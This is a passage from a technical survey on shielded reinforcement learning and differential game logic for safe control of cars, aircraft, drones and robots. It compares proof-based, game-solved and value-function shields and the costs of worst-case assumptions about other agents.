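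In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared using a shield during training with adding one only afterwards. They tested both on a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, while the car in front accelerates and brakes at random. The average penalty was 6,912 with the shield on during training and 11,371 with the shield added afterwards. They also tried better ways to choose a replacement for an unsafe action when several safe ones were available, but the best lowered the penalty by only 5 per cent.

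Across the test problems, unshielded controllers had the lowest costs when training penalized safety violations only lightly, but they were unsafe. Heavier penalties made violations rarer without ruling them out.

### Shields from proofs

A shield needs a way to determine which actions are safe. The experiments here use a proof, a solved game on a finite model, or a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) value function.

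None of these experiments uses a dGL proof. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* derives monitors from its envelopes, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* lists runtime monitors as one use for its results, but the experiments in both papers are about proof and synthesis. The closest work uses dL, which is enough once a designer has an envelope.

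Nathan Fulton and André Platzer introduced shields from dL proofs in 2018 as "justified speculative control". As *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the method starts from a proved model that attaches a condition to each action:

```
(?P; a := A) ∪ (?R; a := −B)
```

Here P describes when accelerating is safe, and R describes when braking is safe. Two monitors run alongside the network. The controller monitor tests whether the proposed action meets its condition, and the model monitor tests whether the model could have produced the change between successive states. According to *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the shield can be used during and after training, and it picks the allowed action to which the network gives the highest probability.

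If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the safety proof no longer applies. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes a partial remedy, in which training uses the distance to states that the model covers to guide the learner back toward them. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fulton and Platzer's follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with several plausible models and discards those that the observations contradict.

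A designer can also verify the network itself instead of using a shield. A program searches all the states that satisfy the model's invariant for one in which the network would choose a forbidden action. If none exists, the network can run unmonitored.

### A shield that learns about its surroundings

A fixed shield has to allow for everything the designer doesn't know, such as the steepness of a railway track. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) developed shields that become more permissive as the system gathers measurements. Their dL proofs contain symbols for the limits on each unknown quantity, and the system tightens these limits while it runs. Measurements are noisy, so a new limit can be wrong. Each new limit uses up part of a "safety budget", which caps the total probability of error. With a budget of ε, the system stays safe with probability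 at least 1 − ε.

One test is based on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. An intruder flies toward the controlled aircraft, and they pass after 40 seconds. The learned controller adjusts the controlled aircraft's vertical acceleration once a second. The aircraft has to be far enough above or below the intruder when they pass, and should otherwise stay near its planned altitude.

Half of the simulated intruders follow the avoidance rules, so they never accelerate downward if they start higher or upward if they start lower. The shield treats every intruder as hostile until it passes two independent compliance checks. One check is not enough because each wrongly clears 1 in 10,000 non-compliant intruders, and the allowed error rate is 1 in 10 million per encounter.

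The table compares learners with no shield, with a fixed shield in the style of justified speculative control, and with the adaptive shield. Higher scores are better, and all numbers are averages over three training runs. Learners with either shield never crashed during training or testing.

| Task | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield (training / test) |
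|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 / 25 |
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 / 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 / 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 / 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 / 0.7 |

Each aircraft encounter takes 40 steps, so the 10,000 test steps cover about 250 encounters. The unshielded controller crashed in roughly one in ten of them, yet its average score was almost the same as with the adaptive shield, so the score is a poor measure of safety.

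The fixed shield reduced the aircraft's score by a third and prevented the robot from completing its task, which is to cross a river by a bridge whose position is unknown. Under this shield, the estimate of the bridge's position never becomes certain enough for the robot to cross, so it loses 0.1 points on each of 50 steps.

Only the aircraft task involves another agent, and the tests didn't include an adversarial one. Each simulated intruder picks one acceleration at the start and keeps it, whatever the controlled aircraft does. The shield's guarantee also covers intruders that react, so the tests were easier than what Feng and colleagues designed the shield to handle.

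These shields require expert work. The five tasks required proofs of 32 statements. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Running the shield took less than 15 per cent of the training time.

### Shields from solved games

UPPAAL Stratego gets its shields by solving games. *SOS* (2019) describes the original procedure. The tool ignores the probabilities in a model with random behaviour, which turns the model into a timed game where the environment may do anything that has some chance of happening. UPPAAL TIGA then solves this game.

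Brorholt and colleagues extended this to hybrid systems in a 2023 study. They divide the state space into small cells. In each round of the game, the controller picks an action and the environment picks any cell that action can lead to. They solve this game like any finite safety game, by removing losing cells until no more can be removed. If the list of cells that each action can reach is complete, the resulting shield is also safe for the original system.

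Computing a complete list can be very slow. For a controller that must hit a ball to keep it bouncing, one exact but cautious method took 41 hours. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulated the motion from a few evenly spaced points in each cell, which took 19 minutes with four points per dimension. These simulations can miss a cell, so the result is no longer a proof. With slightly larger cells and only two points per dimension, they found a run in which the shield failed. With four points, a shielded controller that chose its actions at random never failed in a million runs.

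*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) is a newer tool that synthesizes shields for a broader class of hybrid systems, including some whose controllers don't act at regular intervals. It compresses each shield into a decision tree that allows exactly the same actions, and Stratego can use the shield directly in training.

### Shields from value functions

An HJI shield overrides the network when the state's value falls close to zero, as in the earlier ConDR tests with a pursuing aircraft.

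In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested learned shields in a contest between two four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault.

Each robot has 62 sensor values, far too many for a grid. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a safety controller against a second network that tried to make the robot fail, and built the shield from the result. They then trained the players with the shields on. In simulation, these players won more often than players trained with eight other methods for safe reinforcement learning, and they were the least exploitable, as measured by the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the tests. Since any safety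 violation loses the match, the win rates reflect both safety and skill.

In trials with real robots against a human, the shielded attacker feinted past its opponent to score, and the shielded defender held its line. With the other methods, one attacker ran off the field while turning, another collided with the human, and a defender fell over.

The opponents in this study were trying to win, unlike the random cars and fixed intruders in the other tests. However, the simulations compared complete training methods, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from the shield.

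Wu and colleagues also prove that a shield need not make a player easier to beat. Their theorem assumes a perfect shield, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. If two players with perfect shields reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy in the shielded game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The shield lets through every action of a safe strategy, so a player who could gain from one in the original game could also gain from it in the shielded game.

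A shield that blocks some safe actions can rule out the better strategy, in which case this argument fails. The theorem also applies only to opponents that restrict themselves to safe actions. The robots' shields don't meet the theorem's assumption because they are learned. *MAGICS* (2024), the algorithm used to train them, guarantees convergence only to a local equilibrium, so there may be stronger attacks that never came up in training.

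### One shield for everyone or one each

With several learning agents, a designer can compute a joint shield for the group or a separate one for each agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared these options on a line of cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and each car behind it must stay between 0 and 200 metres from the car ahead.

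A joint shield can allow more actions than separate shields because the cars coordinate, but they have to communicate constantly. It is also much harder to compute. With only two learning cars, the calculation was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

If each shield assumes that all the other cars are hostile, however, only the last car can have one, because no other car can prevent the car behind from ramming it. In the model, a collision damages both cars and brings them to a halt, and a damaged car can't avoid a further collision with the car ahead.

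To solve this, they made each car responsible for the gap in front of it. The last car's shield assumes nothing about the other agents' behaviour beyond the limits of the model. Every other shield may assume that the cars farther back won't cause a crash, but must still allow for the hardest possible braking by the car ahead. Computing one such shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and all nine learning cars in a line of ten could use it.

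Each policy's score in the tests was the sum of its gaps to the car ahead over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. The best shielded policy scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres, with no safety violations. The best policy without a shield scored 16,854, an average gap of at most 19 metres, by driving very close to the car ahead and risking a crash. Many of the runs without a shield were still unsafe at the end of training, even though the learning program was penalised for every violation.

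In a second test, ten units of a chemical plant had to avoid overflowing while keeping their customers supplied. Performance was better with shields. The lowest cost was 172 with separate shields and 291 without any. The shielded units also trained one at a time, which made learning easier, so the shields may account for only part of the improvement.

This method needs an order in which each agent relies only on promises from agents before it. If two agents rely on each other's promises, the argument can become circular. At a road junction where every car must react to every other, there may be no suitable order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this need by searching for sets of individual obligations that together guarantee the group's safety. The learning program then chooses among these sets to get a high return.

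### Three drones and no safe action

Separate safety guarantees for each pair of agents may not keep the whole group safe. A drone might be able to avoid either of two neighbours but not both at once, just as the follower in the convoy game could meet either limit on the gap but not both. In HJI research, a "leaky corner" contains states that look safe for each constraint separately but have no action that satisfies all the constraints.

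In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) combine training and shielding to handle conflicts between constraints. They estimate where these conflicts could arise and train the drones to keep out of those areas. If a drone enters one anyway, the shield deals with the most urgent neighbour first. They also phase the shield in gradually, because a strict shield early in training can keep the drones from exploring enough to learn well.

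In experiments with small drones and simulated air taxis, this reduced conflicts considerably compared with methods that lacked these layers, with little loss in travel time or distance. But the guarantee covers only one pair at a time, and the calculation assumes that both members try to avoid a collision, so neither drone has a guarantee against a hostile neighbour.

### Failures from wrong limits and coarse models

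Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields that rely on uncertain information. When they raised the safety budget for the train with noisy sensors to 0.1 per run, the train crashed an average of 124 times during training. With a budget of 0.001, the average was 0.3, and with smaller budgets there were no crashes. In the aircraft task, a budget of 0.1 raised the score from 6.6 to 10.1 without causing any crashes. This is weak evidence that such a large budget is safe, because the simulated intruders never tried to exploit a wrong limit.

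A coarse model can also leave a shield without any allowed action. In one test problem from the 2023 Stratego study, a voltage converter has to keep its output within half a volt of the target. With large cells and two sample points per dimension, the program found a shield that passed a million test runs. With three or four points, it found more of the cells each action could reach, and the game then had no safe strategy from the starting state. Smaller cells solved the problem, probably because the large ones had grouped safe and unsafe states together.

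In Feng and colleagues' approach, the designer has to prove that every allowed action is safe and, separately, that at least one action is always allowed. In dGL, a proof that Angel wins the game covers both requirements.

### What crash counts and proofs can show

In the 2023 Stratego experiments, a million test runs produced no failures, which supports a failure rate below about 5 in a million with 99 per cent confidence. Feng and colleagues' aircraft completed about 30,000 training encounters without a crash, which on its own supports a crash rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Their theorem sets the limit at 1 in 10 million for every intruder that the model allows.

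Crash counts apply only to the behaviour that occurred in the tests. In the platoon experiment, the front car can drive forward at up to 20 m/s and reverse at up to 10 m/s. The worst case for the cars behind is that it brakes continuously from full speed forward to full speed in reverse, which takes 15 braking decisions in a row. In the simulation, the chance of this from a car already at full speed is about 1 in 6 million, but a real driver could do it on purpose at any time. The shields cover this case, but random tests will almost never include it.

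Tests are needed to show whether a safe controller is useful. The proof for the robot by the river was correct, but only the test scores showed how badly the robot performed with a fixed shield. Trials on real hardware can also reveal errors that a proof about the model cannot detect, such as a model that ignores slippery floors or a leader that reverses.

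## What the worst-case assumption costs, and ways to relax it

Most of the guarantees so far rest on the worst-case assumption that the other agent may take any action the model allows, including the most harmful one. For the follower car, we can calculate how much this assumption restricts the controller.

With up to T = 0.5 seconds between decisions, the worst-case limit at a gap of 3 metres is 6 m/s. Suppose we know that the leader never drives slower than 8 m/s. It then moves at least 4 metres in half a second, so the follower can cover 7 metres without a collision and may drive at 14 m/s. But if we are wrong and the leader stops, the follower ends up 4 metres past the point of collision.

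The worst-case assumption also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. A follower driving at 10 m/s needs a gap of 5 metres under this assumption, but only 1 metre if the leader never drops below 8 m/s. If all cars are 4 metres long and drive at 10 m/s, a lane carries 4,000 cars an hour with the longer gap and 7,200 with the shorter one.

Part of this conservatism comes from a crude physical model that lets the leading car stop instantly, which no real car can do just by braking. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the follower takes half a second to react. A gap of just over 10 metres is enough, however hard the leader brakes within that limit. If the leader could stop instantly, the follower would need 50 metres. It therefore makes sense to set realistic physical limits before assuming anything about the other driver's intentions. Even these limits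 have exceptions, because a car that hits a parked truck stops faster than its brakes allow.

### Games that no controller can win

In some games, the controller has no winning strategy against a worst-case environment. In Isaacs's pursuit game, the evader escapes if it is at least as fast as the pursuer. But if the pursuer runs at 6 m/s and the evader at 5 m/s, the pursuer can close the distance by at least 1 metre per second by always heading straight for the evader, whichever way the evader runs. Starting 30 metres away, it catches the evader within 30 seconds.

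Ordinary traffic can produce the same result. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an automated car between two cars with human drivers. They found states from which the automated car could stay safe when only the driver in front was hostile, but none when both drivers were, even though the automated car could accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared and the others at only 1.5.

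This is because the distance between the two outer cars does not depend on the middle car. If the front car brakes while the rear car accelerates, their closing speed grows by 3 metres per second every second. If all the cars start at the same speed with a total of 60 metres of free road between them, that space is gone in just over 6 seconds.

Bahati and colleagues then replaced the hostile rear driver with a standard formula from traffic research, in which a driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks. Demon could now choose only the driver's reaction time, and some states became safe. Bahati and colleagues did not test the formula against recorded drivers, and they warn that any such model will sometimes fail to match what people do.

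### For and against the worst case

A worst-case proof does not depend on predicting other drivers, so it stays valid if their habits change. The rule u·T ≤ g protects the follower whether the leader is drunk, hostile or braking for a dog.

The main argument against the worst-case assumption is that ordinary driving requires some trust. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) computed a worst-case unsafe region for highway driving and found that it included cars travelling side by side in adjacent lanes, since either driver could swerve. A car that avoided this region could hardly use a busy highway.

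Needless manoeuvres can also be dangerous. A car that swerves to avoid an unlikely attack by one driver may move into the path of another driver whom the model leaves out. An operator might plausibly switch off a safety system that keeps interfering, which would leave no guarantee, but none of the driving studies here tested this.

The worst-case assumption hurts performance more in crowded surroundings. In the earlier test on about 1,600 air traffic cases, worst-case regions raised only three false alarms. Aircraft normally keep miles apart, while cars in adjacent lanes pass within a few metres of each other.

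### Narrowing the other driver's actions

One way to relax the worst-case assumption is to use data to limit what the other driver may do. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, started with about 4,300 driving actions from a program trained on recorded traffic to predict how cars will move. They sorted these actions into six modes, such as braking, turning left and driving round a roundabout. For each mode they computed a separate unsafe region, assuming the other car can accelerate and turn only as cars in that mode do. If a car's movement fits no mode, the controller uses the region for the car's full physical limits.

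They tested this in simulations of a T-junction and a roundabout. The cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times with no safety controller, once with the worst-case controller and twice with the narrower regions. In five of the six test cases, the narrower regions also reduced the automated car's average deviation from its planned path by 15 to 37 per cent. In the sixth, the deviation rose by 69 per cent. The automated car moved to the kerb to avoid the other car, and a second controller, which protects it from kerbs, then pushed it further off course.

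The other car in these simulations always did what the program predicted, so the results show how much correct predictions help, but not how often real drivers depart from them. Li and colleagues calculate the probability of safety by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability of the mode. If these were 95 and 90 per cent, the probability of safety would be 85.5 per cent.

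*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) proposes estimating the other driver's limits during the drive, accounting for the negotiation between the two cars.

Leung and colleagues learned a general limit on behaviour instead of a set of modes. They assumed that sensible drivers avoid positions from which they could no longer prevent a crash. From highway driving without collisions, they learned how quickly drivers are willing to close in on another car. They then computed the unsafe region for the most harmful driver who still respects this limit. The table compares the result with the worst case and with two simpler assumptions, looking two seconds ahead:

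| Assumption | States marked unsafe | Unsafe only in the worst case | Unsafe only under this assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned limit | 9.77% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Both cars brake fully without steering | 11.92% | 1.52% | 2.52% |
| Both cars keep their speed and direction | 12.22% | 1.49% | 2.79% |

The learned limit removes about an eighth of the region that the worst-case assumption marks unsafe. That fraction understates the benefit if cars spend much of their time in the removed states, such as driving alongside each other. The two simpler assumptions mark more states unsafe than the worst-case assumption does, because under them the automated car can't steer away from danger.

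Leung and colleagues also scored recorded traffic on US 101 in Los Angeles, which included no collisions. A negative score means a state is unsafe. The learned limit made almost no difference in the tightest situations, where the lowest score was −0.38 under the worst-case assumption and −0.37 with the learned limit. Fewer than 5 per cent of scores were negative in both cases. These negative scores are not necessarily mistakes, because a driver can get out of an unsafe state if the other driver doesn't exploit it.

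The guarantee fails if a driver breaks the learned limit, as Leung and colleagues point out. They do not report how often this happened.

### How often drivers break a learned limit

Some methods let the designer choose how often a limit may fail. Shih (2019) constructed zones that contained a person's path with probabilities from 0.75 to 1 in a simulated collision-avoidance task (*Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*). A designer who chooses 0.75 accepts a known risk that the person will leave the zone one time in four. The harder problem is ensuring that real drivers leave a zone as rarely as predicted.

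In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021), Cheng, Murray and Burdick tested this on drone recordings of German highways. They fitted zones that a car should leave with only a small probability δ, and counted how many cars left them within two seconds. They made the task unrealistically easy by giving the models the lane each car was heading for and training data that included cars in almost identical situations.

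Zones based on the normal distribution were accurate only for δ of 1 per cent or more, at best. For rarer events, the predicted probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. A method that assumes no distribution did much better for δ above 10 per cent, but quickly became unreliable below that.

Driving requires far smaller failure probabilities. If a guarantee fails with probability 0.001 in every 10 seconds, we should expect a failure about every 3 hours. Cheng and colleagues argue for a probability of at most 10⁻⁸, or about one failure in 32 years of continuous driving. The data needed is inversely proportional to this probability, and they estimate that 10⁻⁸ would require recordings of trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

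Even with enough data, the zones might not improve much on the worst case. At a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the fitted zone already reached into the neighbouring lanes, because drivers occasionally swerve.

Much less data exists for some road users. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) models a car and a cyclist as opponents in a zero-sum game. It notes that crash records are plentiful but recordings of normal encounters are scarce. The crash records also contain little information about the situation before the crash.

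### Players who help when it costs them nothing

A designer can specify the other agent's goal instead of predicting its actions. In *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (2025), Butte and Platzer give each player a separate goal. The formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel has a winning strategy for P when Demon's goal is Q, and [α](P, Q) means that Demon has a winning strategy for Q when Angel's goal is P.

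Neither player ever gives up their own goal, but if several moves achieve it, they choose one that also lets the other player win. A player who cannot win does not help.

For example, in the game `x := 1 ∩ x := 0`, Demon chooses the value of x and Angel wants x = 1. In dGL, Demon picks 0 and Angel loses. In the new logic, if Demon's goal is just "true", he wins either way, so he picks 1 and Angel wins as well.

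The rule can give players a reason to help early. In another of Butte and Platzer's examples, Angel and Demon choose sweets for each other. If Angel gives Demon a lemon sweet when he wanted strawberry, Demon has already lost and has no reason to give Angel the one she wants.

A third example involves two aircraft that need juice for their passengers:

```
o = 0 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨{t′ = 1}; {o′ = 1}ᵈ⟩(o = 3, t = 5)
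```

Angel first decides how much tomato juice t to put in Demon's tank. Demon then decides how much orange juice o to put in Angel's. Angel wants exactly 3 litres of orange juice, and Demon wants exactly 5 litres of tomato juice. Neither could win against a hostile opponent, because each controls only what the other needs. Under the new rule, Angel pours 5 litres, Demon pours 3, and both win.

Their winning regions therefore overlap, which is impossible in dGL. There can also be states from which neither player can win. Suppose Angel wants 3 litres of orange juice without giving away any tomato juice (o = 3 and t = 0). No outcome now satisfies both players, so they compete. Angel can refuse to pour tomato juice and Demon can refuse to pour orange juice, so neither can force a win. Determinacy still holds when the players' goals are exact opposites.

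Butte and Platzer prove that every game of this kind splits into two ordinary ones:

```
⟨α⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q) ∨ ⟨α⟩P
```

Here α⁻ᵈ is α without its dual operators, so Angel makes both players' choices. She wins if the players could achieve both goals together, or if she could win against a hostile Demon. The new logic therefore expresses nothing that dGL cannot. Its advantage is that most of a proof can treat both cases together.

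This rule suits another agent with its own goal, but not things that nobody chooses. In the follower game, Demon controls the clock as well as the leader's speed. If he also wants to avoid a collision, he can let no time pass, and Angel then wins at any speed, as in the trivial version where she controlled the clock herself.

### When each side expects the other to give way

Butte and Platzer's motivating case is two planes on a collision course. A single controller for both planes would avoid the problem but is impractical when there are many planes. Modeling the encounter as a zero-sum game assumes that the other pilot is trying to crash, which is safe but too cautious.

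A simplified version shows how much the assumption matters. Two planes fly straight toward each other at the same height, each at 100 m/s. Each can climb or descend at 10 m/s but can't turn, and they must pass with at least 100 metres of height between them. The distance at which our plane must start to climb or descend depends on what the other plane does:

| The other plane | Distance needed |
|---|---|
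| Copies our plane's climb or descent | No distance is enough |
| Stays at its height | 2,000 metres |
| Moves the opposite way | 1,000 metres |

Since both pilots want to pass safely, they have a joint strategy for doing so from as little as 1,000 metres apart. But suppose each pilot knows this and expects the other to act. At 2,000 metres, either could still prevent a collision alone if the other stayed level. One second later the planes are 1,800 metres apart, and one plane has time to climb only 90 metres. Both pilots now have to act, and they have to move in opposite directions because the planes will collide if both climb.

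Two separate proofs, each assuming that the other pilot will act, would not reveal this danger. In semi-competitive dGL, both players win only if a single joint play achieves both goals, and in that play at least one plane must change height. The players also take turns and see each other's moves, so the second pilot knows which way the first has gone. Real pilots need a shared rule or a radio message to know this.

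Drivers usually share the work of avoiding a collision without talking to each other. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used real driving data to learn how drivers divide this responsibility in different situations (*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*). An automated car can then do its share without assuming the worst about everyone else. However, the shares together must be enough to avoid the collision. If two merging cars need 10 more metres between them and each leaves 6 to the other, each adds only 4, so the gap grows by 8 metres instead of 10.

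### Coalitions among three players

Adding a third player solves the problem of the helpful clock. In three-player dGL, Butte marks every choice with the number of the player who makes it. The players in a coalition try to achieve all of their goals together, and everyone outside it may be hostile. A formula can state that at least one coalition on a list can win, or that every coalition on the list can.

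In the follower car example, we can make the follower player 1, the leader player 2 and the clock player 3. If the two drivers form a coalition, they must avoid a collision whatever the clock does. At a gap of 3 metres, the follower may then drive at 15 m/s if the leader drives at 9 m/s or more. If the follower plays alone, its limit is again 6 m/s.

A larger coalition controls more choices but also has more goals to satisfy. In the earlier filling-station example, the car driver and the attendant win together, but a coalition of all three players fails because it would have to supply the motorcyclist as well.

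As described earlier, the game reduces to one in dGL once the coalition is fixed. Butte uses this to prove that every formula of the three-player logic has an equivalent in dGL. The claim that some coalition can win translates into several dGL formulas joined by "or", and the claim that every coalition can win translates into formulas joined by "and". Three players can form only seven coalitions, so the resulting formula is always finite. Conversely, any dGL game becomes a three-player game if players 1 and 2 together take Angel's part.

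The three-player logic therefore adds no expressive power, and its proof system is relatively complete in the same sense as dGL's. Butte leaves case studies and an implementation in a theorem prover to future work, so nobody yet knows how convenient the logic is for realistic traffic problems.

### When an assumption fails on the road

In dGL, a designer can write an assumption about the opponent as a test, like the airship's condition C. With `!(8 ≤ w ≤ 10)`, the proof covers only leaders that drive at 8 to 10 m/s, so it guarantees nothing if the leader slows to 5 m/s. But the theorem states this assumption explicitly, so readers can see it.

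Traffic rules are one source of such assumptions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them, but calls perfect compliance unrealistic. When someone breaks a rule, the rules do not prevent the accident, but they do identify who was responsible for it.

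Cheng and colleagues suggest contracts that rule out particular kinds of deception, such as appearing to let another car merge and then speeding up and hitting it. Such a contract would exclude some of the most harmful behaviour while still allowing for sudden braking, but they have not tested the idea.

A monitor in the car can check whether the leader keeps to the assumed limits, but it may detect a violation too late. At 14 m/s and a gap of 3 metres, the follower cannot react before the collision. Li and colleagues' controller goes back to using the worst-case region when the other car's movement fits no known mode. By then the automated car may already be inside that region, where no strategy is sure to work. To be certain of recovering, a car must stay in states from which it could also win without the assumption. For the follower, this means returning to the original limit of 6 m/s.

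A designer can instead prove a weaker guarantee for the case where the assumption fails. Suppose the follower may drive at 10 m/s or at the worst-case limit g/T, whichever is higher, but never faster than 8 + g/T. At a gap of 3 metres, it may drive at 10 m/s. If the leader never drops below 8 m/s, the cars never collide. If the leader does drop below 8 m/s, the cars may collide, but the follower will be going no faster than 10 m/s, because any higher speed the rule allows is safe even in the worst case. Both guarantees concern the same rule, so the designer can prove them separately in dL.
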